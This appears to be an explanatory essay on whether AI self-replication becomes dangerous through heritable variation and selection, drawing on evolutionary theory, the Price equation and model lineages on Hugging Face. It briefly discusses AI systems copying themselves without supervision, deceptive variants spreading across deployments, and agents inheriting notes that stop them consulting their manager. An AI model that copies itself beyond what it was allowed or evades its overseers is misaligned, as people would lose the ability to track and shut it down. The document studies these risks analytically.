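# Heritable variation and selection as the test of dangerous AI replication

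## Copying, evolving and the proposed criterion

AI replication means making another working copy of an AI system. Many proposals for governing AI would forbid systems to copy themselves, since people might lose count of the copies and be unable to switch them all off. A rival view, drawn from evolutionary theory, holds that copying becomes dangerous only when the copies differ, later copies inherit the differences, and some variants spread at the expense of others. Under these conditions, the population of copies can change in ways that nobody chose.

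The debate began in 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that economic and national competition would subject AI systems to natural selection and so make them selfish. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that people decide which AI systems to build and release, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and that breeding need not produce selfishness. In 2026, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems might soon undergo Darwinian evolution. Boudry answered them, and in July 2026 the journal PNAS was still publishing letters about the debate.

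### What goes into a copy

A ban on copying would rule out ordinary AI services, which depend on it. A company whose chatbot has millions of users loads the same model onto many machines and runs thousands of copies at once, with more at busy hours and fewer at night. Software starts and stops most of these copies, and no person approves each new one. So neither the number of copies nor the lack of human approval is enough to distinguish dangerous copying from routine operation.

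The core of what the company is copying is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy like other large files. The system also includes instructions, a text in which the operator sets the model's role and limits. Many systems also have a memory, meaning notes that the system saves and reads back later, and tools, meaning other programs that the model can call, such as a web browser or a command line. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent.

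Weights on a disk do nothing until a person or program loads them onto a computer with enough processing power. A running copy is one executing instance of a model, together with its instructions, memory and tools. Two running copies can have identical weights but different instructions, memory and tools, all of which can remain after the copies stop running. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) among the things that may persist from one AI system to the next.

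The debate borrows its vocabulary from biology. The examples below follow a colony of bacteria and a service that runs AI agents.

| Term | Meaning | In biology | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | The making of a further working copy, by whoever or whatever makes it | A gardener grows a second rose bush from a cutting | An operator starts the same agent on another machine |
| Self-replication | Replication that the system itself carries out | A bacterium divides | An agent copies its own files to another computer and starts them there |
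| Lineage | A line of copies linked by descent | One bacterium and all the cells that come from it | An agent, its copy, and the copies of that copy |
| Heredity | Copies resemble the copies they come from, because something passes between them | Both daughter cells receive the parent's DNA | A new agent starts with the notes that an earlier agent saved |
| Variation | Copies differ from one another | One cell has a gene that lets it survive penicillin | One agent's notes contain a trick for finishing jobs faster |
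| Fitness | The expected number of further copies that a copy leaves, counting its own survival | In penicillin, the resistant cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours | Operators start more copies from the faster agent |
| Selection | The make-up of a population changes because variants differ in fitness | Resistant cells come to fill the colony | Agents with the trick come to fill the service |

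The same trait must both vary between copies and be inherited. Two copies of a chatbot will give different answers to the same question because the software picks words partly at random, but the next copy doesn't inherit those differences. If one copy has a note describing a trick, and the note is passed to the next copy, that difference is heritable variation. A service with ten thousand identical copies has no heritable variation, however fast the operator adds more.

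Researchers disagree about how much a system must do by itself for its copying to count as self-replication. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set a strict standard, under which a system reproduces itself only if it makes the copy independently of everything else. Copying a file fails this test because the operating system has to supply the copy command. But every AI system would fail it too, because each needs hardware and an operating system. So would the influenza virus, which can multiply only by using the machinery of the cells it infects. For judging danger, it makes more sense to ask whether the system started and completed the copying, using whatever machinery it found.

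Evolution does not require self-replication. Farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years by controlling which of them reproduced. A ban on self-replication is therefore different from a test for evolution. The ban would prohibit an agent from copying itself ten times without any change, which is not evolution, but it would allow a service's operators to keep restarting the most successful agents with their notes intact, even though such a service may well be evolving.

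### Butler's machines and von Neumann's automaton

The English novelist Samuel Butler imagined that last case in June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, he treated machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent. In his account, the watch had descended from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks might one day go extinct. He wrote that usefulness to people, or "subservience to the use of man", plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He later developed these ideas in his novel *Erewhon*.

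Butler wrote that machines would always need people to help with the birth of their young, though a few lines later he allowed that people might give them reproductive organs because it would be in their interest. He still expected machines to gain supremacy as people depended on them more each day, and his remedy was to destroy every machine. The letter is speculation and offers no evidence about real machines, but it contains a coherent story in which machines vary, descend from one another, undergo selection and gain supremacy without ever copying themselves.

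What a machine's reproductive organs would look like, Butler could hardly conceive. The mathematician John von Neumann worked it out on paper in the late 1940s. He started from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, so one would expect machines that build machines to run downhill, each simpler than the last. Living things make their equals, and over many generations their descendants have grown more complicated. Von Neumann's design for a machine that could do the same has three working parts and a tape:

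- A, a constructor, which reads the description of a machine and builds that machine from loose parts;
- B, a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- C, a controller, which sets A and B to work in the right order;
- φ(A+B+C), a tape that carries the description of the other three.

C first makes B produce two copies of the tape. C then makes A build a new A+B+C from one copy, which A uses up. Finally, C attaches the other copy to the new machine and separates both from the parent. The product is (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C), the same as what the process began with. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes a version in which B makes a third copy, which the parent keeps so that it can reproduce again.

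The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that this avoids an infinite regress. If the tape also had to describe the offspring's tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Because B copies the tape without interpreting it, the tape need only describe A, B and C.

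The same arrangement makes evolution possible. Suppose the machine also has a part D that does some other job, so that the tape is φ(A+B+C+D), and a random accident alters one mark on the tape. If the mark belongs to the description of A, B or C, the offspring will usually be unable to reproduce. If it belongs to the description of D, A builds a machine with an altered part D′ and B copies the altered tape. The offspring is then (A+B+C+D′) + φ(A+B+C+D′), and every later generation has D′ too. Zhang and colleagues point out that such changes, repeated over generations, let variants survive and reproduce at different rates, which is Darwinian evolution. A dent in the parent's own D doesn't change the tape, so the offspring don't inherit it. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a change alters whatever the next copy is made from.

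A quine, a program that prints its own source code, is a small relative of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. Zhang and colleagues show that the parts of the two correspond one by one. A quine prints the same text every time it runs, so its copies have no variation for selection to act on. Von Neumann had encountered the same difficulty with growing crystals, which make more of themselves but which nobody wants to call self-reproducing. He suggested that one solution was to reserve the term for things that can also undergo inheritable mutations.

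### Four claims inside one criterion

The evolution criterion makes a similar distinction, but for safety purposes. It holds that AI replication is dangerous only when copies carry heritable variation and compete under selection. People tend to use that statement to make four separate claims, which need different evidence.

1. Without heritable variation and selection, AI replication is not dangerous.
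2. With heritable variation and selection, AI replication is dangerous.
3. Heritable variation and selection change the kind of danger, from bounded to adaptive.
4. Bans should therefore target open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation and does not settle at a fixed goal or optimum.

The word "only" in the criterion strictly commits its defender to claim 1 and nothing else. The geneticist W. F. Bodmer (2022) makes a bold statement along these lines in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay on a popular history of AI. He recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He answers that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate with no human intervention "while continually improving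 their replicative potential". He adds that without self-reproduction or replication "computers can never be an existential threat to humans", unless they set off a nuclear explosion by accident.

The more sweeping of these two statements does not amount to claim 1, because it makes replication the condition and leaves out variation. It concerns computers that do not replicate, so nothing follows from it about computers that replicate without varying. Bodmer's own comparison even suggests that replication without variation can be dangerous. He warns of a virus engineered to be virulent and easily spread, and says that the danger "lies in the ability to reproduce". Such a virus could kill a great many people before it evolved any further. His remark about continual improvement does come close to claim 1, but only for the danger of computers taking over from humans. He grants that autonomous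 armed drones could be dangerous without self-replication. He also grants that an AI system that kept improving itself could cause problems, but he sets the case aside because it is not replication. He does so rather quickly, since such a system might become very capable before it ever made a copy.

Boudry and Friederich distinguish more carefully between copying and evolving. They say AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that have regained control of their own breeding. Such systems could then start to evolve by natural selection, but only "if there also is a source of variation". Boudry and Friederich do not claim that copies without variation would be harmless. They class most computer viruses as things that copy at different rates without any source of mutation, and computer viruses do plenty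 of damage. They also leave open that a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in which natural selection played no part.

The two camps agree on claim 2 more than their exchange of letters suggests, once we distinguish who or what does the selecting. Müller and colleagues describe a breeder scenario, in which humans set the measure of success and control which variants reproduce, and an ecosystem scenario, in which variants succeed by spreading and persisting in an open environment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but disputes how close it is. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry lists further common ground, including the view that the debate on AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. They disagree about the breeder scenario. Selection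 by breeders also meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection, and it has produced docile animals such as dogs. Claim 2 is therefore too coarse, because it does not specify who or what decides which copies multiply.

Claim 3 is more modest and perhaps easier to defend. Identical copies can do what the first copy could do, in many places at once. That may be very bad, but a defence that stops one copy should stop the others. An evolving population can get round the defence, as bacteria get round penicillin, because the defence itself selects for variants that survive it. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of letting physical robots evolve, argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough for serious harm, since robots might cooperate as ants and wasps do, and that the risks are hard to foresee mainly because the system keeps evolving. Müller,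 in an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, called evolving AI systems "particularly hard to control". These arguments rest on analogies with living things, and neither source reports an AI population that has escaped control by evolving.

Rana and Singh change the question from "How capable is this model?" to "Can this system become a lineage?" They give the example of a model that deceives its users, which is a problem in any case, but which they think is a larger one if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and undergo selection across many deployments.

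The "therefore" in claim 4 is the weakest step in the argument. Someone could accept the first three claims and still want to ban copying, because copying comes first and is easier to see. Müller and colleagues reason this way about experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves. They write that evolution did not produce this ability, but that the ability could make the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry and Friederich think the evolutionary danger is remote, but they still want humans always to stay in control of how AI systems reproduce. Rana and Singh ask for both records of AI lineages and a rule against unsupervised self-deployment. None of them proposes to leave copying alone and regulate only evolution. There is a case for the words "open-ended" in claim 4, however. Engineers use variation and selection every day as a search method, inside closed systems and towards goals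 they set, and a ban on everything that evolves would forbid that work too.

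## When differences among copies lead to selection

Copies that differ, and that pass on their differences, do not necessarily evolve. Some variants must also multiply faster than others. The standard conditions for this are Richard Lewontin's, and both sides of the AI debate rely on them. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
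2. Differential fitness: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritable fitness: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

A population will change as long as its members vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and those differences are passed on to offspring. Lewontin left genes out of these conditions because it makes no difference how offspring come to resemble their parents, and he thought the conditions could apply to molecules, cells or whole species.

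In a restatement best known from a 1985 book, he replaced the third principle with a simpler one, that offspring resemble their parents in the trait that varies. An example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) shows why this is an improvement. In his example, tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, but only for one generation. If height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even though being tall no longer helps anyone. Likewise, a company that favours fast agents for a month and then stops will still have a larger share of fast agents than before.

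*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses something close to the later version and calls the third condition retention. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions because there will be many different agents, developers will base new ones on old ones, and the more accurate or efficient ones will spread. He thinks even a system trained from scratch retains something from its predecessors, because developers reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked.

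### Taking the conditions away one at a time

Suppose a shop runs 1,000 agents that answer customers' emails. Some have a note describing a quick way to look up an order. The shop starts more copies of whichever agents clear the most emails, and each new copy gets its parent's notes. All three conditions hold, so the note spreads.

If every agent already has the note, there is no variation. The shop can keep copying its fastest agents, but copying any of the others would produce identical copies.

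There is no differential fitness if the note concerns something that doesn't affect speed, such as whether to end an email with "Regards" or "Best wishes". New copies inherit the habit, but neither version tends to leave more copies than the other. Each version's share of the copies may still rise or fall by chance, which biologists call drift.

The shop could remove heredity by starting every new copy from a master file with no notes in it. Agents that discover the quick method would still get more copies, but each copy would have to discover the method again, so the agents would not improve however strictly the shop selected among them.

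Two variants can differ in fitness in one environment but not in another. Lewontin describes an experiment in which the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical in the mixture, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, a mutant that began as 1% of the molecules would outnumber the original after about 26 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and there was no selection between them. Determining whether a population of AI copies is under selection therefore requires examining both the copies and the environment they run in.

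Lewontin's three conditions are not quite sufficient, though he called them both necessary and sufficient. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's later textbook, describes a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but the offspring are slightly shorter than their parents. The two tendencies can cancel, leaving the average height unchanged even though all three conditions hold.

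### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two tendencies. To use it, give each copy a number z for the trait of interest. In the shop, z is 1 for an agent with the note and 0 for an agent without it, so the average of z is the share of agents that have the note. Let w be the number of copies that an agent leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it is still running. Let Δz be the average z of the copies it leaves, minus its own z. Then

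change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average of w, and E means an average over all the agents in the first generation. The covariance of w and z, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with the note tend to leave more copies than agents without it, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of overall population growth.

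The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance. The second term is zero if every copy is exact and negative if copies tend to lose the note. It gives more weight to agents that leave more copies, because their copying errors affect more of the next generation.

The equation follows from the definition of an average. Each agent contributes w copies with an average trait of z + Δz, so the average in the next generation is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the change. Since Cov(w, z) is defined as E(wz) − w̄z̄, this change is the sum of the equation's two terms.

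Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 agents have the note. They multiply by 1.1 per generation, so 10 become 11, while the other 990 stay at 990. The average w is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.001. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and dividing it by 1.001 barely changes it. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero. The share of agents with the note therefore rises by about 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 1.1%, which agrees with a direct count of 11 in 1,001.

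The advantage compounds, so the note's share passes half at generation 49, when about 1,067 agents have it and 990 do not. If p is the share, the covariance is 0.1 × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Around that point the share rises by about 2.4 percentage points per generation, and then the rise slows. When p reaches 0 or 1, there is no variation left, so the first term is zero and further copying cannot change the population through selection.

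The second term matters when copying is imperfect. If 5% of these agents' copies lack the note, its share at first rises less than half as fast as it would with perfect copying. If 10% lack it, the second term outweighs the first and the note becomes rarer, although agents with it still leave more copies than agents without it.

The example assumes that all the agents multiply on the same schedule. Godfrey-Smith points out that many definitions of natural selection make this assumption without stating it. He imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.4 a day. An agent could gain the same kind of advantage if operators copied it sooner, even if they made no more copies of it.

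Differences in survival can also cause selection. If the shop shuts down its slow agents and starts no new ones, the make-up of the population changes because of a difference in fitness, so selection has occurred. Godfrey-Smith is reluctant to call this evolution by natural selection when nothing reproduces, though he accepts that it can be part of a longer process that does qualify.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as formal support for applying Darwinism to AI. The equation does support him on one point, since nothing in it refers to genes or even living things. But it is true of any two groups linked by descent, whether or not they are evolving, so it cannot show that AI systems will evolve. Using it to predict their evolution requires values for w and Δz, which nobody knows for AI systems that do not yet exist.

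A positive covariance also doesn't show that the trait caused the extra copies. Godfrey-Smith discusses a trait that does nothing itself but spreads because it tends to occur in the same individuals as a useful one. Suppose that the agents with the quick method also have an instruction in their notes not to bother the manager with questions. That instruction will spread too, even if it doesn't make them faster. Godfrey-Smith would not count this as evolution of the instruction by natural selection, because he requires the trait to cause the difference in reproduction. The distinction may matter little to the shop's manager, since the agents stop asking questions either way.

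### Selection without scarcity

According to the evolution criterion, copies must compete to be dangerous. Lewontin thought natural selection could occur without scarcity, so the copies may not need to compete for a limited resource such as processing power. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin also recalled Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles for life against the drought.

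Scarcity does change what happens to the less successful variants. So far, the number of agents in the shop has been unlimited. Suppose instead that the shop has processing power for only 1,000 agents and shuts down the surplus at random after each generation. The table shows the average result expected with and without that limit.

| Generation | With the note, no limit | Without the note, no limit | Share with the note, either case | With the note, limit of 1,000 | Without the note, limit of 1,000 |
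|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1.0% | 10 | 990 |
| 1 | 11 | 990 | 1.1% | 11 | 989 |
| 25 | 108 | 990 | 9.9% | 99 | 901 |
| 49 | 1,067 | 990 | 51.9% | 519 | 481 |
| 75 | 12,719 | 990 | 92.8% | 928 | 72 |
| 100 | 137,806 | 990 | 99.3% | 993 | 7 |

The note's share rises equally fast in both cases, because random shutdowns remove both kinds of agent in proportion to their numbers. The original 990 survive as a small minority without a limit, but with one they are almost gone by generation 100, even though they are no worse at answering emails than they were at the start. Luck also matters more under the limit, because only ten agents carry the note at first and random shutdowns might eliminate it before it could spread.

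Population geneticists distinguish between hard and soft selection. Under hard selection, an individual succeeds by meeting a fixed standard, regardless of how others do. For example, if a shop shuts down every agent that makes more than one mistake per hundred emails, all of its agents might pass, or none. Under soft selection, individuals succeed by doing better than others competing for the same places. If a shop keeps only its best 1,000 agents, an agent that qualifies this month may not qualify next month, because the others have improved. Both kinds of selection can change the make-up of the population, but only under soft selection one agent's success reduces another's chances. A limit of 1,000 agents has this effect even when shutdowns are random, because the extra copies of the faster agents take up places.

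The word "compete" in the evolution criterion is ambiguous. If it means only that some variants multiply faster than others, it adds nothing to the requirement of selection. If it means that copies displace one another, the criterion would not cover agents spreading through a large supply of idle computers, since there would be room for all of them. The first, broader meaning makes more sense in a safety test, because a population could change a great deal before it ran out of room.

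Plentiful resources may even help a population evolve. A complicated new trait usually needs several changes, and the last of them has to occur in an individual that already has the others. As *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains, selection makes this more likely by increasing the number of such individuals. The chance depends on their absolute number, not their share of the population. When resources are plentiful, the numbers of all types can rise together, as happened when rabbits multiplied in Australia. At generation 100, the shop without a limit has nearly 140 times as many agents with the note in which a further improvement could arise as the shop with a limit. A cap on processing power would reduce the supply of new variants, though it wouldn't stop selection.

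Competition for places still has a large role in the theory. Matthewson (2015) argues in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the populations that undergo natural selection in its fullest form. On this view, both shops evolve, but the shop with a limit is a clearer case of Darwinian evolution.

### From paradigm to marginal cases

The idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian comes from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He places populations between paradigm cases, which clearly have all the important features of Darwinian evolution, and marginal cases, which have some of them only weakly. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in a set of reviews with the same title, describe five of his scales: the accuracy of inheritance, the amount of variation, the degree of competition over reproduction,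 the smoothness of the fitness landscape, and how much success depends on an individual's own character.

If copying is too inaccurate, errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them. In the shop, where the note gives a 10% advantage, it cannot spread if more than about one copy in eleven loses it. If the advantage were 50%, the note could spread as long as fewer than a third of the copies lost it. So no single level of accuracy separates populations that evolve from those that don't, as Godfrey-Smith pointed out in 2007. Hendrycks is right that any resemblance between one version and the next satisfies the minimal condition, but the resemblance may be too weak for improvements to build up. Perfect copying, however, produces no new variants.

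A fitness landscape is an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design and the height of the ground is its fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small difference to fitness, and a population can climb by many short steps. On a rugged one, most steps lead to a sharp drop, and the population gets stuck on a poor design. Deleting a random character from a computer program often stops it from working. Deleting a sentence from an agent's written instructions is more likely to leave an agent that still works, but a little differently, so selection has more working variants to act on.

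The last scale concerns why some copies multiply. If an operator starts more agents in Tokyo at nine in the morning because customers there are waking up, the agents in Tokyo multiply regardless of what their notes contain. Most cells in a human body are in a similar position. As Dennett and colleagues explain, whether a cell belongs to the line that produces eggs and sperm depends on its location, not on its merits. Our cells descend from single-celled organisms that competed with one another, and the evolution of many-celled bodies largely suppressed that competition. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinizing, and cancer partly reverses it. A company could de-Darwinize its agents by starting them all from one master file and discarding their notes. The master file would then have the role of the eggs and sperm, and nothing an agent learned at work would reach the next generation.

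Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's scheme against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think this leaves open how Darwinian it is. Developers borrow from rival systems, so lines of descent merge as well as branch, and they often redesign large parts of a system at once. Above all, intelligent people direct the process. Godfrey-Smith agrees that variation can be directed and says natural selection may then explain less, but he still counts the process as natural selection. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. The two positions are compatible, because human direction can change what evolution is likely to produce without stopping it. To question whether evolving AI systems would become selfish, Boudry and Friederich need to show only that human direction changes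 the likely results.

A law against evolving AI has to either cover a system or not, even though evolution comes in degrees. A law based on Lewontin's conditions alone would cover far too much. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Newer browsers kept many features of older ones, users moved to those they preferred, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. Boudry and Friederich observe that many products in a free market meet the same conditions. But a law that covered only paradigm cases might miss the email agents, since the shop's managers decide which of them to copy.

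Laws often set limits on continuous quantities. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is useful, even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed, because speed is a single number that the police can measure. Godfrey-Smith's scheme has several scales, and legislators would have to decide how much weight to give each. With good records of which copies came from which, an inspector could in principle calculate the selection term of the Price equation. But the inspector would first have to choose a trait, and the records might not include the one that mattered.

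A population can also move along these scales quickly, a point *Evolution and Natural Selection* makes about selection processes in general. If a company starts every agent from the same master file, the agents' notes can't evolve. If it changes one setting so that new agents inherit the notes of the most successful old ones, selection can begin with the next batch of copies, even though the machines and the model stay the same.

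## How AI copies could come to differ and pass the differences on

The agents in the email shop differed because some had written down a useful trick. Among living things, most new differences start as accidents, mainly errors in copying DNA. Computers make so few copying errors that AI systems could hardly evolve this way. For AI copies to differ in ways that later copies inherit, a person or a program has to introduce the changes.

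### Accidental errors and the error threshold

A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits per weight, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. If copying flips one bit in every 10¹⁵, a copy contains 0.016 wrong bits on average, so only about one copy in 63 has any error. The real rate varies, and Boudry and Friederich list equipment quality, noise and cosmic rays among its causes.

Most of those errors would have no noticeable effect, because each alters one weight out of a trillion. A few would turn a small weight into an enormous one and might break the model. Operators can catch almost all copying errors with a checksum, a short number that software computes from every bit of a file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the software discards the copy and makes another.

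DNA copying is much less accurate than digital copying. Boudry and Friederich give a raw error rate of about one in 100,000 letters, which proofreading and repair reduce to at most about one in ten billion in cells like ours. A human cell copies about six billion letters each time it divides, so the reduced rate allows up to 0.6 new mutations per division. The assumed rate for digital copying is 100,000 times lower than the DNA rate after repair. *Imitation of Life* (2011), which describes artificial organisms for ordinary computers, treats copying mistakes as negligible and concludes that such an organism needs its own mutation engine, code that alters its copies.

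Too many errors are as bad for evolution as too few: like the shop's note, an advantage cannot spread if too many copies lose it. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how this limit depends on the length of a message. Let u be the chance of an error in each symbol and L the number of symbols. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose the best version of the message leaves σ times as many copies as the other versions, and ignore the rare errors that restore it by luck. The best version can then hold its place only if

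σ × e^(−uL) > 1, or equivalently uL < ln σ

The average number of errors per copy is uL. If the best version leaves twice as many copies as the rest, uL must stay below about 0.7. The error rate per symbol must therefore stay below about 0.7% for a message of 100 symbols and 0.007% for one of 10,000. Beyond this error threshold, faulty versions replace the best one, even though it is still the fittest.

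File copying makes far too few errors to reach the threshold, but an agent that briefs its successor in its own words might cross it. Suppose it paraphrases 40 rules and has a 2% chance of garbling each one. Only 45% of successors would receive all 40 intact. If agents with the full set leave 50% more copies than their rivals, each leaves an average of 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.67 intact successors for every copy a rival leaves, and the full set disappears. With ten rules, the average is 1.23 and the set survives. An agent can avoid the problem by copying the file of rules exactly and then editing one line. Software can therefore combine near-perfect copying with changes of any size, whereas in DNA the errors that supply new variation also damage what is already there.

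### Deliberate sources of variation

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks does not specify whether variation among AI systems would come from copying errors or from designers, or whether the changes would be small or large. Current practice suggests that nearly all of the variation is deliberate and that the changes range from small to large.

| Source | What changes | When the next copy inherits it | Who or what makes the change |
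|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples | Many or all of the weights | Whenever someone copies the new weights | Developers, or anyone else with the weights and enough processing power |
| Adapters | A small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay the same | If the adapter file goes with the model | The same people, at lower cost |
| Merging | The weights of two or more models become one set | Whenever someone copies the merged weights | Developers, or a search program that tries many mixtures |
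| Edited instructions | The text that sets the model's role and limits | If new copies start from the edited text | Operators, or an agent with permission to edit |
| Memory files | Notes from earlier work | If new copies load the old notes | Usually the agent |
| New tools and code | Programs that the model calls, or the program that runs it | If new copies can use the same programs | Programmers, or agents that write code |

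Models with altered weights already account for a large share of downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models derived by fine-tuning made up 21% of downloads, and models derived by continued pretraining (more of the general training that comes before fine-tuning) made up 16%. Another 4% were models derived by quantization, which deliberately makes a less exact copy by rounding the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

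Adapters require few resources because they are small. Part of a model might be a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. A common kind of adapter leaves those weights unchanged and trains two thin grids, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, with 262,144 weights between them. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized grid of corrections, which the software adds to the original. The adapter is 0.4% of the size of the grid it modifies, and people can attach it to any other copy of the same model.

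The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. This requires models with the same layout, and it works best when both descend from the same original. *Evolutionary Model Merge* describes a more elaborate method from the company Sakana AI, in which an evolutionary search tries different proportions for mixing the weights and different routes through the parent models' layers. The search produced a Japanese-language model that could reason about mathematics, without additional training. This belongs to the breeder scenario because people chose the parents and the goal, although the search program set the mixture.

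Instructions, notes and tools are easier to change than weights, and an agent can often change them unaided. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during one uninterrupted run. No agent in such a run has descendants, so the changes are not yet heritable variation. If an operator starts ten new agents from the refined files, all ten inherit the first agent's changes. Whether a change is heritable can therefore depend on what someone decides after the agent has made it.

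### Inheriting what a parent learned

An AI agent that passes its notes to its successors can pass on what it learned. This is close to what biologists call Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that offspring could inherit traits their parents had acquired. The idea is mostly wrong about animals. A blacksmith's children, for example, are not born with stronger arms because their parent worked at the forge. According to the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI differs from organisms in this way and in its ability to improve by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

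The Price equation shows how much faster this could be. In the email shop, selection raised the note's share from 1% to 1.1% in the first generation. Suppose instead that all agents leave the same number of copies, but 5% of those without the note discover the trick before being copied and write it down. The first term of the equation is then zero and the second is 0.05 × 0.99, or about five percentage points, so the share rises from 1% to about 6% in one generation. It passes half in 14 generations, compared with 49 under selection alone. The population adapts without selection among the agents, so a safety test that checks only for selection would miss it.

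Experiments with simulated robots support part of this. In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) compared two systems in which robots learned during their lifetimes, but offspring inherited the learned parts of the brain in only one. Jelisavcic, Glette and colleagues (2019), in *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots*, had earlier evolved both bodies and brains, so each newborn robot had to learn to control an unfamiliar body. They divided the robot's controller into a part tied to its body and a part that could move to a body of a different shape. Robots that inherited their parents' improved version of the second part benefited from the head start, though how much depended on conditions. The researchers rewarded speed of movement, a simple, measurable goal. An agent's notes can also contain false beliefs or bad habits, which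 its successors inherit just as readily.

Useful changes can also pass between lineages. One agent can copy another's notes, and a developer can merge two models or move an adapter from one to the other. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance genes from other lineages. If a complicated ability needs two changes, transfer allows them to occur in separate lineages and be combined later, whereas both would have to occur in one line of descent if offspring inherited only from a single parent.

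Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing helps make AI development less Darwinian, because natural selection weakens as lines of descent become tangled. Bacteria are a good reason to doubt that selection weakens much. Gene transfer is especially common among bacteria, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, yet doctors regularly see them evolve resistance to new drugs. Transfer does make it harder to say which lineage is evolving. An adapter that developers attach to a hundred unrelated projects has its own lineage, and it may spread while the models that first carried it go out of use.

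### Family trees on Hugging Face

Open models provide a large record of descent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the links that developers had recorded. One tree starts with a model from IBM's Granite series and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model had eighteen children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

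Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, rather than its weights, as its DNA. This metadata consists of labels that state the model's licence, languages, task and so on. They counted the terms in the labels, gave more importance to rare terms, and measured how similar the results were for pairs of models. They left out merges so that every model had only one parent, and they repeated the analysis with other measures of similarity and with model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models.

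Models in the same family resembled one another more than models picked at random. But siblings were on average more alike than a parent and its child, so the children must have been changing in the same direction. If each child had instead differed from its parent by a few random mutations, two siblings would have differed from each other by both sets of mutations and been less alike than a parent and its child.

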